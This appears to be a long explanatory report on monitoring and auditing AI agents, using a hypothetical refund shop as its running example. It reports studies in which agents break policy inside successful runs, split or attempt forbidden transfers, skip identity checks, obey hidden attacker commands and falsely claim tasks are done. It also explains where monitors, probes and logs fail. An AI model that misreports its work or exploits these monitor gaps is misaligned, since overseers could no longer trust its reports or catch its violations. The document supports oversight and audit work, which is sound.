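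In a harder test, Apollo Research, a UK company that evaluates AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into real coding traces. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. This reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

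The refund shop couldn't copy this design unchanged, because Claude Code's user is usually the person whose permission counts, whereas the shop's customer may be the attacker. A customer who writes "your manager has approved this" hasn't authorised anything. The shop's monitor would need the policy and the order records to judge a refund, so it would have to read some of the tool results that Anthropic removes. The shop could limit those results to fields that customers can't edit, such as the price, delivery date and card.

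### Probes

The simplest probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b, with an alarm when s exceeds the threshold.

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations at one token, w₁ to w_d are the weights and b is a constant. Suppose there are only three activations, 0.5, 2.0 and −1.0, with weights of 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −2. The score is 0.5 + 3.0 − 0.5 − 2 = 1.0, which sets off an alarm if the threshold is 0.

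Researchers run the model on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, save the activations, and use a standard statistical method to find the probe weights that best separate the two groups. The probe therefore learns from labelled examples of both kinds, whereas Naagarajan and Streif's activation detector learned only from successful runs.

Probes need little compute because they use activations the model has already computed. A probe that reads 10,000 activations needs 10,000 multiplications per token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs roughly 100 billion, so the probe adds about one ten-millionth to the computation. A second language model might add several percent or more. OpenAI says its misalignment monitoring uses a significant amount of compute.

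OpenAI uses such classifiers on Astra mainly to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful text, the system pauses the reply for a separate check and resumes it if the check finds nothing wrong. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains new classifiers for each one. It is also investigating activations as another way to detect misaligned behaviour, now that the chain of thought reveals less.

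The main difficulty is that live inputs differ from training examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), using probes to detect requests related to cyberattacks. Existing probe designs that worked on short inputs worked less well on long ones.

If a probe averages its scores across all tokens, it can miss a short suspicious passage in a long text. Suppose 20 suspicious tokens each score 5 and every other token scores 0. The average is 0.5 in a 200-token message but 0.005 in a 20,000-token trace, which could easily fall below the threshold even though the suspicious passage is the same. A probe can use the highest score instead, but then longer texts are more likely to trigger false alarms.

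Kramár and colleagues developed probes that handled long inputs better. These probes still needed varied training examples to cope with other changes, such as multi-turn conversations and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Combining probes with a language model gave the best accuracy while using little compute, since the language model, which takes more compute to run, had to read only part of the traffic. The work informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini.

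A shop that rents its model has to rely on the provider's probes, which may be trained to detect other problems. A probe for cyberattacks wouldn't flag an unrequested refund for a coffee grinder. A shop that hosts an open-weight model could train its own probe, but it would need labelled examples and would have to repeat the work after changing models.

### When the monitor makes the same mistake

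However, the monitor may have the same weaknesses as the agent. AI companies often use one of their own models to watch another. The two may share training data and methods, so the monitor could misunderstand a request in the same way as the agent. A hidden command that misleads the agent might also mislead a monitor that reads it.

Suppose an agent's monitor misses 17% of violations, and the operator adds a second monitor with the same miss rate. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about 3% of violations (0.17²). If they always miss the same ones, the second monitor adds nothing. The real figure is probably in between, and the operator can't calculate it from the two miss rates alone.

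*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider had more similar errors, but the more accurate models also made similar mistakes across providers. Buying the monitor from another company may therefore help less than expected. The study tested answers to questions rather than judgements about agents' traces, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for monitoring.

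People and models can also miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode's classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers rejected only 6 of these (5%), compared with 13.6% of all dangerous commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have rejected about 16. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed also looked less dangerous to people.

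Supporters reply that monitors should differ in what they read as well as in which model they use. Anthropic argues that its classifier complements a chain-of-thought monitor. The classifier can catch a harmful action that follows harmless-looking reasoning, while the chain-of-thought monitor can catch a harmful plan behind normal-looking actions. OpenAI's tests of Astra partly support this. Monitors that saw Astra's actions caught far more sabotage than those that read only its reasoning, but actions alone were often not enough to tell whether a poor result was deliberate.

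The shop could reasonably combine rules for amounts and cards, a second model that compares each refund with the customer's request, and the provider's own monitor if the shop can get its alerts. A hidden command that fools the second model can't override a $200 limit written in ordinary code. The second model might catch an unrequested refund below that limit, which the rule would allow.

Using different monitors doesn't help when they all rely on the same wrong interpretation. If a shop's instructions describe every question about returns as a "refund request", the agent may refund a customer who only asked about returning a coffee grinder, and every language model that reads those instructions may approve the refund. Staff are likely to discover the mistake only if they also read some of the runs that no monitor flagged.

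## The case for complete records and audit

Staff can review runs that no monitor flagged only if the organisation has kept records of them. Auditors, regulators and incident investigators therefore prioritise records, because they expect every live monitor to miss something. Rao and colleagues quote a participant in one of NIST's workshops who asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?"

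Recording a $900 payment doesn't stop it, and a log is useful only if someone reads it. Supporters accept this, but they point out that the other methods depend on records too. Baselines come from past runs, engineers test new rules by replaying old traces, and they need labelled traces to measure a monitor's error rates.

An audit log has to be more complete than the logs engineers keep for debugging. An engineer looking for a slow tool can work from a sample. If the shop kept a random 10% of its traces, it would still notice delays, but the trace for a disputed refund would be missing nine times in ten.

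The cost of storage is rarely a good reason to keep fewer records. If a run takes up 25 kilobytes, 10,000 runs a day produce about 46 gigabytes in six months, which would cost around a dollar a month to store at typical cloud prices. Agents that work for hours produce far more, and protecting and reading the records costs much more than storing them. Many companies still seem unprepared. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

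### Where to record

Wang and colleagues compare 16 logging systems by where they observe an agent, what they keep and how they capture it. A system can observe the whole run, each call to a model or tool, or the messages that agents send one another.

Records of the whole run link its steps, and records of single calls add detail, such as the exact request to the payment tool. Records of messages between agents become important when the shop divides the work among them. Suppose one agent talks to customers and another makes payments. The first sends the second the message "customer verified, refund order 5512", and the second pays. If the shop logs only the payment agent's tool calls, an investigator will see a payment but no identity check, and won't know what led that agent to pay.

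Most of the systems record an agent's own activity well, but they cover messages between agents less consistently. The record must show which agents took part and how their work was connected, as well as what happened at both ends of an exchange. The harm may even be in the messages themselves. *AgentLeak*, one of the studies in the survey, found that agents can expose private data to one another even when the final answer contains none.

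### What to record

| Information | Example for the refund agent | What an investigator can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | The agent, the run, the customer and the state of the case | Who acted, and in which case |
| Inputs and results | The arguments of `issue_refund` and the payment company's reply | What the agent requested and what came back |
| Metadata | Time, duration, tokens and cost | When it happened and how much work it took |
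| Reasoning | A plan, or a summary of the model's thinking | What explanation the model gave |
| Permissions | The right to pay refunds up to $200, and any staff approval | Whether the agent was allowed to act |

Wang and colleagues found that logs usually contain the first three but less often contain reasoning or permissions. Software can copy a tool's inputs and results as they pass through it. Reasoning is available only if the model outputs it, and someone has to design the system to attach the relevant permission to each action.

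The record should show the permissions in force when each action was taken. If the shop lowers its approval limit from $200 to $100 in October, an auditor who checks September's refunds against the new limit will wrongly flag some that were within the limit when they were made.

Here is a complete record of one payment, entry 6 in the trace of the kettle refund.

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
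| Run and step | Run 48213, step 6, following step 5 |
| Time | October 5, 2026, 14:02:07 UTC; took 0.8 seconds |
| Agent | `refund-agent-01`, software version 3.2, instructions version 27 |
| Acting for | Customer 881, identity confirmed in step 3 |
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5 requested; same model named in the response |
| Tokens | 1,900 read, 120 written |
| Request | `issue_refund`, order 5512, $45, card ending 4417 |
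| Facts used | Order 5512 belongs to customer 881; delivery on September 29; paid with card ending 4417 |
| Reasoning | Provider's summary: inside 30 days and below $200 |
| Permission | Agent may pay refunds up to $200; policy version 14; no approval needed |
| Gate | Allowed; identity, date, card and amount all passed |
| Result | Payment accepted, reference R-77120 |
| Previous hash | 9f2c… |
| Hash | 41be… |

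The payment reference is probably the most useful field for an auditor, who can use it to find the payment in the payment company's records. Labelling the reasoning as a summary stops later readers from treating it as the model's own words. The last two fields protect the record from later changes, as explained below.

### How to capture it

The shop can put logging code inside the agent's software or observe the agent from outside. With the first approach, a wrapper around each tool logs every call the agent makes to it. The wrapper has access to the context of the call, such as the customer's message and the agent's plan. But it works only with the software it was written for, and a bug or an attacker in that software could stop the logging.

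A gateway or the operating system can record what passes through it from outside the agent. AgentSight, a system in the survey, does this with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs in the core of the operating system. It captures the agent's exchanges with the model and its effects on the computer without changing the agent. A general tool of this kind, which records running Linux applications without changes to their source code, reached version 1.0.0 in October 2026.

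An auditor has more reason to trust a record made outside the agent, because the agent's own software can't leave things out of it. But a gateway that logs a call to `issue_refund` may have no record of which customer's message led to it. Wang and colleagues found that only a few systems combine outside records with records from the agent's own software.

Combining them is difficult because the evidence is in several places. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. For one refund, the shop may need records from its agent software, the model's provider, the order database, the payment company and the system that staff use to approve refunds. Delays between these systems also make it impossible to record their exact state at one moment.

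The shop could remedy this by creating a run number at the start of each run and attaching it to every call. Many payment services let a business add its own reference to a payment, so the shop could put the run number there. An investigator could then search for run 48213 in each system instead of matching amounts and times.

### A shared format for agent logs

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for software from different companies to report what it does. Its basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation, with a link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for AI agents' operations and the fields used to record them.

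OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* (2026) shows what a run looks like in this format. For the kettle refund, an `invoke_agent` span would cover the whole run and contain five `chat` spans, one for each call to the model, and four `execute_tool` spans.

The agent conventions require software to record the name of the operation and the model's provider. Software should also record the agent's identifier and version, and the conversation's identifier, when they are available. The conventions recommend recording token counts and which model answered. Recording the text of messages and instructions is optional and off by default.

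By default, tools that follow the conventions don't capture prompts or tool arguments, because these can contain sensitive data. That is sensible for debugging but leaves a serious gap for auditors. The shop's log would show that `issue_refund` ran for 0.8 seconds but not the amount or the card, so a $45 refund and a $900 refund would look the same. The shop might not notice that these details were missing until it had to investigate a refund.

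Some fields can also be wrong. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so logging software may record "openai" when a different company hosts the model. The conventions suggest also checking the model's name and the server's address.

The conventions still have the status "Development", as do OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which cover individual model calls. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, Boyu Wang (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 so they could develop at their own pace. As of August 21, that repository had no official release.

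Companies can use the conventions anyway, and many do. But older logging tools are supposed to keep using their current version of the conventions unless someone changes the setting, so two tools in the same company may give the same field different names. The company should save the version with each record, or an auditor may struggle to read the record two years later. Support for the format also varies. In May 2026, Claude Code could export metrics and individual events in it, but support for full traces was still in beta.

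Wang and colleagues point out that shared names don't guarantee shared meanings either. One program might create an `execute_tool` record for a call that the gate blocked, while another creates one only if the tool ran. An auditor who counted refunds from these records would get different totals for the same activity.

### An identity for each agent

Suppose the shop lets its refund agent log in as Dana, a member of the customer service team, because her account already works. The records of a $900 refund later show that Dana both requested and approved it. An investigator can't tell whether she did both, the agent did both, or the agent requested the refund and she approved it.

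Letting the agent use Dana's account creates other problems too. The agent gets her right to approve refunds above $200, so it can approve its own. A monitor that builds a baseline for the account will mix her habits with the agent's. If the shop suspects that someone has hijacked the agent and closes the account, that also stops Dana from working.

A shared account for several agents avoids implicating an employee but is otherwise little better. If the refund, stock and marketing agents all use it, the account needs the permissions of all three, so the marketing agent can pay refunds. If a customer's address leaks, the database's log shows only that one of the three agents read it, and the shop has to stop them all.

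With separate identities, each agent has its own credential (such as a secret key) and only the permissions it needs. The record should name the agent and the person it is acting for, and include any step where one agent passes work to another. One system in the survey does this at a gateway between agents and outside services, where it links each action to the delegation and authorisation behind it.

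The name in a log doesn't prove which agent acted, since any program can write `refund-agent-01` in a text field. The payment company or the database has to check the credential and record the result in its own log. Two versions of an agent can also behave differently under the same name, so the record above includes the versions of the software and instructions.

Rao and colleagues found that agent identifiers were not yet standardised or mature. One proposal in their literature review would add credentials for agents to OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol for giving software limited access to an account. Hidden marks in AI-generated text are a weaker alternative because users can remove them. No identifier helps if employees use AI services through personal accounts, because the company's records won't contain that activity. Workshop participants described such use as a real problem.

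### Making later changes visible

One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. The same doubt applies to records, because the shop controls the log an auditor will use to judge the shop. A manager could change a $900 refund to $90 before the auditor arrives.

A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash is a short value that a formula computes from data, and even a small change to the data gives a different hash. The chain works like this:

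1. The log starts with a fixed value, h₀.
2. When a new record r arrives, the software joins it to the previous hash and hashes the two together: h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ r(i)), where ‖ means joining.
3. The software stores the new hash with the record.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the shop's control, such as the auditor.
5. To check the log, the auditor recomputes every hash from the beginning, then compares the results with the stored hashes and with the copies received earlier.

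A toy formula shows why a change breaks the chain. Suppose each record is just the amount of a refund, the starting value is 1, and the hash is the last three digits of

7 × previous hash + 13 × amount.

The first refund is $45, so its hash is the last three digits of 7 + 585, which is 592.

| Refund | Original hash | Correct hash after someone changes $900 to $90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $45 | 592 | 592 |
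| $30 | 534 | 534 |
| $900 | 438 | 908 |
| $20 | 326 | 616 |

If the manager changes only the amount, the log still contains 438 where the hash should be 908. If the manager also replaces 438 with 908, the next hash, 326, is wrong because it was computed from 438. The manager could quickly recompute every hash to the end of the log by computer. The log would then be consistent, but its last hash would be 616, and the auditor already has 326.

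This is why the chain needs the outside copy. If the shop sends a hash once an hour, someone with full access can still rewrite or delete anything recorded since the last copy without breaking the chain. Sending hashes more often shortens this period.

The toy formula would be useless in practice because it gives a refund of $1,900 the same hash as one of $900. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

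Shops sometimes have to delete personal data, but they can't delete it from a log that nobody can change. One solution is to store the customer's text and a random number outside the log, and put only a hash of the two combined in the log. The shop can later delete the text and the random number without breaking the log's hash chain. The random number stops someone from guessing a short text, such as a name, and checking the guess against the hash.

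### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed a record since the software wrote it, but not that the record was true or that the log is complete. If a hijacked agent writes "customer requested refund" when no customer did, the chain will preserve the false note.

Events can be missing from the record for ordinary reasons. The software may crash after making a payment but before recording it, or a developer may turn off logging during a test and forget to turn it back on. The agent may also find a way to reach a service without going through the gateway. A November 2026 post on OpenTelemetry's blog points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The logging software can write a short entry every minute, even when there is nothing to report, so that a missing entry reveals a fault. But these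 entries show only that the logging software is running, and the agent could still be acting somewhere the software doesn't observe.

The best way to fill the gap is to compare the agent's log with the logs of the systems it acts on. The payment company has its own list of refunds, which the agent's software can't edit. If that list contains 3,002 refunds made with the agent's credential on one day and the agent's log contains 3,000, at least two refunds need an explanation. The shop should match the refunds one by one, because the totals can be equal even if the agent's log leaves out a real refund and includes an invented one.

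Reading an order doesn't create a payment to check, but the order database can log every order opened. Comparing that log with the agent's own would show that the hijacked agent read 40 customers' orders, even if the agent's log showed only one. However, the comparison is only as reliable as the database's log. It may find nothing if the agent has permission to edit that log or uses a credential that the shop doesn't know about.

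### An audit of one month's refunds

Suppose an outside auditor examines the shop's refunds for September. The auditor first recomputes the hash chain and checks the log against the payment company's list, because studying individual runs is of little use if the log has large gaps.

The auditor then chooses some runs for what they involve, such as every refund above $200, every payment missing from the log and every run that led to a complaint. The auditor also picks 300 of the month's refunds at random. If none of these contains a violation, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of the month's refunds do. The shop shouldn't choose the sample, because it could leave out runs it wants to hide.

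For each run, the auditor rebuilds the sequence of events from all the logs, including messages between agents and calls the gate blocked. Links between entries show the order of events more reliably than timestamps do. If the payment company's clock is two seconds slow, the payment will appear to come before the request for it.

The auditor next checks each action against the permissions policy that applied that day. For a $900 refund, the approval must be from the staff's own system, cover that order and amount, and come before the payment.

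Finally, the auditor compares what the agent told the customer with what happened.

| Agent's message | Agent's log | Payment company's record | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $45 refunded | $45 accepted | $45 to the right card | The records agree |
| $60 refunded | $60 timed out | No payment | The customer is still owed $60 |
| $30 refunded | $30 timed out, then $30 accepted | Two payments of $30 | The shop paid twice |
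| None | Nothing | $120 to an unknown card | The agent's credential made an unrecorded payment |

An output-quality check would probably have passed the first three replies. The double payment is also easy to miss in the agent's log. The payment company completed the refund on the first attempt, but its reply arrived too late, so that attempt looks like a failure.

Software can do part of this work. ProvenanceGuard, one of the systems in the survey, splits an agent's answer into factual claims and checks whether the tool results support each one. AudAgent turns a written privacy policy into formal rules and compares them with how the agent handled data. Both still need reliable records. For example, ProvenanceGuard could confirm that a reply matches a tool's result, but the result might be out of date.

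### When detailed logs are not enough

Wang and colleagues conclude that "detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence". Which records are sufficient depends on the question. An investigator can check whether an agent refunded the right amount using the order and the payment, but needs the approval record to find out whether staff approved the refund, however many other fields were logged.

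Later analysis can't recover what nobody recorded. Tools such as Watson try to fill the gap by inferring the reasoning that might have led from an agent's inputs to its outputs. The reconstruction can suggest where to look, but an investigator shouldn't treat it as a record of how the model reached its decision. Wang and colleagues recommend labelling which parts of a record were observed directly and which parts a person or model summarised or inferred.

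They also suggest removing one type of information at a time to learn which types matter. For instance, the shop could take 20 past incidents that it already understands and ask a colleague to explain each one without the permission records. If the colleague does much worse, the shop needs those records. If removing another field makes no difference to any question the shop cares about, it can stop collecting that field and reduce the amount of sensitive data it holds.

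Even a complete log mostly shows what happened and in what order, so finding the cause may require an experiment. In the coffee grinder case, the agent refunded a customer who had only asked about returns. An investigator might suspect a line in the agent's instructions about closing cases quickly. DoVer, another system in the survey, tests this kind of suspicion by changing the relevant message, instruction or plan and rerunning the rest of the task.

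The shop could replay the customer's question 50 times with the line and 50 times without it. If the agent pays an unrequested refund 20 times with the line and once without it, the line is very likely part of the cause. The replays must use a copy of the database and a fake payment tool, or the shop will pay real refunds. They also need the same model and settings as the original run, which may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model. Wang and colleagues add that outside systems and high costs can rule out this kind of test.

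### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on AI logs. Four of its articles set the main duties, which apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

| Article | Who it binds | Duty | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | No period |
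| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, and keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan | No period for logs |

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require logs to be kept for at least six months. The period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. The post-market monitoring plan required by Article 72 is part of the system's technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years.

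The Act uses "provider" differently from the rest of this discussion, to mean the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A shop that builds its own agent on a rented model may therefore be both its provider and its deployer.

Refunding kettles isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so none of these four articles would require the shop to keep logs. If the same agent also judged whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that use would be on the list.

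These duties do not apply to high-risk systems yet either. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 27, moved that date to December 2, 2027, and moved the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, to August 2, 2028.

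The Act leaves companies a lot of freedom over what to log. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 states only the purposes the logs must serve, such as identifying risks and supporting later monitoring. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a hash chain or any other protection against changes.

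Outside the EU, binding rules mostly come from laws about particular industries or computer systems in general. The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to log what AI agents do, but some narrower rules can cover them:

- California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years.
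- US securities rules require brokers to store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or with a full history of changes.
- US health privacy rules require hospitals and insurers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data.
- China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

The refund shop's most immediate duty probably comes from a contract. Card companies require businesses that handle card data to follow a security standard called PCI DSS. Under this standard, businesses must keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months ready for analysis, and may use shared accounts only as an exception. But the standard mainly protects card data, so a shop could follow it fully and still have no record of why its agent paid a refund.

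## Does a good output show that the system behaved well?

Complete records cost money to keep and take time to read, so a shop with happy customers might ask whether it needs them. Security engineers, safety researchers and auditors mostly don't accept that a good output shows the agent behaved well. Product teams often do accept it when, for example, the agent pays the right refund to the right card and the customer gives five stars, especially if their tests score the state the agent leaves behind as well as its reply. Several studies from 2026 found violations in successful runs, at rates ranging from under 1% of those runs to more than 80%.

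### How a good result can hide bad behaviour

An agent can reach the same end state by several paths. The refund agent, for example, can skip the identity check and still pay the right refund. An agent can even pass tests by doing nothing. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) trained an airline agent to avoid forbidden changes to bookings, but the training went too far, and the agent made no changes at all in 60 test runs. It still passed 31.7% of them, because the correct end state in those runs was an unchanged database. The untrained model passed 21.7%.

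An agent can also do harm that the test doesn't measure. The hijacked agent that read 40 customers' orders changed nothing in the order database, so it would pass a test of the database's final state. Someone who read its reply would find the copied addresses. If the agent had opened the orders without copying anything, both the database and the reply would have looked normal.

Finally, the agent can attempt something it shouldn't and fail. Suppose it tries to pay a $900 refund without approval, the payment service is down, and it passes the case to staff. The shop loses nothing and the customer gets proper service, but the refund would have gone out if the payment service had been working.

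### Violations in successful runs

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), a paper from the travel technology company Amadeus, examines how agents achieved their successes on τ-bench. Its method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, uses four consistency checks to compare what an agent read, said and did with one another and with the written policy.

| Check | What it compares | How the refund agent could fail |
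| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy compliance | The policy and the agent's actions | It opens an order before checking the customer's identity |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy and what the agent says about it | It tells a customer that returns close after 14 days, when the policy allows 30 |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it did and its tool calls | It says it has paid a refund but never called `issue_refund` |
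| Data faithfulness | Tool results and what the agent reports | It reads $45 in the order and tells the customer $54 |

Two more tests ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. Each of the six gives a 1 or a 0, and the final score multiplies them by the benchmark's own result:

gated score = success × compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × intent × questions answered

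A single false statement about the policy therefore turns a success into a 0. Cao and colleagues call such a run a "corrupt success".

Three models each attempted every retail and airline task four times. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, with access to the policy, the reference solution and the full transcript.

| Model | Retail: passed, and passed with no violation | Airline: passed, and passed with no violation | Share of successes that were corrupt |
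| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79%, 58% | 60%, 44% | 27% in both |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61%, 27% | 48%, 30% | 56% and 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68%, 16% | 40%, 9% | 76% and 78% |

A retailer that chose between Kimi and Mistral on success alone would pick Mistral, but Kimi completed more retail tasks without a violation.

Many of these violations could have been false positives, so Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes that the judge had found in the airline runs. They confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. In some of the others, the judge had flagged a harmless difference in wording, such as "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable". This is good evidence that the violations were real, but it doesn't show how many the judge missed, because the team read only the runs the judge had flagged.

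The review also found some runs that passed by accident. The simulated customer occasionally confirmed a change and ended the conversation in the same message, and the run passed because the agent had no chance to make the change.

Sharma and colleagues reached an even higher figure with a tool called AgentPex, which writes its own list of rules:

1. Software converts each trace into a standard form, with the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the log of messages.
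2. A language model extracts rules from the instructions and tool descriptions. It makes a separate request for each type, such as rules about replies, the order of steps, forbidden sequences of tools and valid arguments. It may extract only what the text states explicitly.
3. From the customer's task, the model predicts which tool calls the agent should make and, where it knows the starting state, how the run should end.
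4. A language model compares the trace with each set of rules and gives it a score from 0 to 100.
5. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score on any set that the tool treats as critical.

In one τ²-bench run, a customer with seven flight bookings asked the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to find and cancel the duplicates. It cancelled the right two and got a perfect score from the benchmark, but AgentPex gave the run 85. The agent had not rechecked the bookings to confirm the cancellations. It had also made subjective comments, such as telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and four times it had combined a tool call with text for the customer, which its instructions forbade.

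Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. But most of the violations AgentPex found in Claude's runs (449 of 723) consisted of combining text and a tool call in one message, which makes no difference to most customers. Without that rule, the 83% would probably be much lower. Other findings were more serious, such as OpenAI's o4-mini skipping a required identity check seven times before changing customers' accounts.

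People checked 13 of the tool's flags by hand and found them all genuine, though this was a small sample from one of the three domains. The tool can count one mistake twice if the model puts the same instruction into two sets of rules. Checking a run takes about two minutes and costs about 2 cents, so the refund shop could check all its runs for about $190 a day. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will stop reading the alarms if trivial and serious ones arrive together.

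### Attempts that leave no mark on the result

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried to measure how much misbehaviour stays hidden when software blocks it. They built a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. They gave two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, the same requests in three settings: without tools, with tools and a bank that allowed violations, and with tools and a bank that blocked them.

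One example is a request to move $2,000 as an "internal correction". Without tools, the model refused and cited the limit. When the bank allowed violations, the model sent two transfers of $1,000. When the bank blocked them, the model tried to send the whole $2,000 and failed. Across all the requests, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules when it had no tools, but with tools it broke the rules or tried to in 85% of the runs where the wording made the transfer sound like an internal adjustment.

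The study's best-known comparison used requests that required some arithmetic. Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs with blocking, but completed one in 41% of runs without it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley conclude that judging by outcomes greatly understates the risk.

The size of that gap is doubtful. The two rates come from separate runs, and it's unclear why so few violations went through at a bank that allowed them. The reason may be how the runs were counted, since the design had 50 runs per setting but the comparison gives a total of 100. If those 100 runs include both settings, 41 completed violations would be 41% of all runs but 82% of the 50 in which a violation could succeed. The models are also old, and the study covers only one kind of task.

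When the bank blocked a transfer, the account balances did not show that the model had tried to make it.

### False claims of success

The shop has no reference answers for live requests, so in practice a good output often just means a reply that sounds right.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs in which the agent said it had completed the task but the database showed that it hadn't. Unlike the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found, these runs fail the benchmark. But a customer who reads "your refund has been processed" can't tell that the agent failed until the money doesn't arrive.

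Eight models failed 1,730 of 9,876 τ²-bench runs, and in 616 of these failures (36%) the agent claimed success. The share was just under half for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecom was the only domain with such a check, so the difference may have other causes. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen's reasoning often explained why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

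Advani then asked five language models to read runs and judge whether the agent had completed the task, using several prompts. The highest AUROC for any combination of model and prompt was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's final message. Giving it the full description of the correct result didn't help (0.63). The judges seem to have treated a confident ending as evidence of success. Naagarajan and Streif had a similar result on τ-bench with a smaller judge, which called 99% of runs failures and ranked them no better than chance. None of these judges is among today's strongest models, so newer ones might do better.

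A simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. If staff could review 10% of runs, the classifier would direct them to 72% of the false claims, while the best judge would direct them to 13%. Half of the classifier's flags would be wrong. The classifier also has to learn each domain's vocabulary. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain mostly reversed the drop.

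The classifier did almost as well without the agents' final messages. This matters because Advani identified the false claims by searching those messages for phrases such as "successfully", which could make the task easy for a classifier that reads the same words. The pattern also appeared on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents manage email, payments and music. Some of these agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field, and of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 76% were recorded as "success". On this benchmark, the classifier read only the sequence of calls and scored 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54.

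For the refund agent, the best remedy is probably for the shop to compare each reply that mentions a refund with the payment company's record, as the auditor did for September, rather than to use a judge or a classifier. Advani also recommends direct checks like this when the stakes are high.

### Evidence that success often means compliance

The best evidence for relying on outcomes comes from the airline tests in Yu's study of training. Yu, also NOMOS's lead author, wanted to use a gate's verdicts to train the agent it guards. The agent attempts each task several times, and the gate then checks the recorded runs. Successful runs without a violation become good examples, runs with a forbidden call become bad ones, and the training makes the agent favour the good ones.

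In 480 airline runs without a gate, the agent succeeded 189 times, and 10 of those successes (5%) contained a violation. With the gate on, 1 in 152 successes did. According to Yu, violations are rare among successes because a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run also fails the task.

The figure of 1 in 152 is poor evidence about what agents do when nothing stops them, because the gate blocked most violations. The result also depends on the agent. For NOMOS, Yu and colleagues tested a different model without a gate, and 17 of its 98 successful airline runs (17%) contained a violation.

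On AgentDojo, successful runs were more often non-compliant, because an agent can complete the user's task while also obeying an attacker's hidden command. Of 570 successful runs, 71 (12%) contained a call that the gate would have refused. In 26 of those 71, the gate was wrong, because it would have refused an action the user had requested. Without those 26 runs, the share is 8%.

Yu's training experiments partly support both sides. When the agent learned only from good examples, selecting them by success alone worked nearly as well as selecting them by success and compliance, because most successful runs were also compliant. On new tasks under attack, 30.8% of the agent's runs contained a violation when the examples were selected by success alone, compared with 28.8% when they were selected by both.

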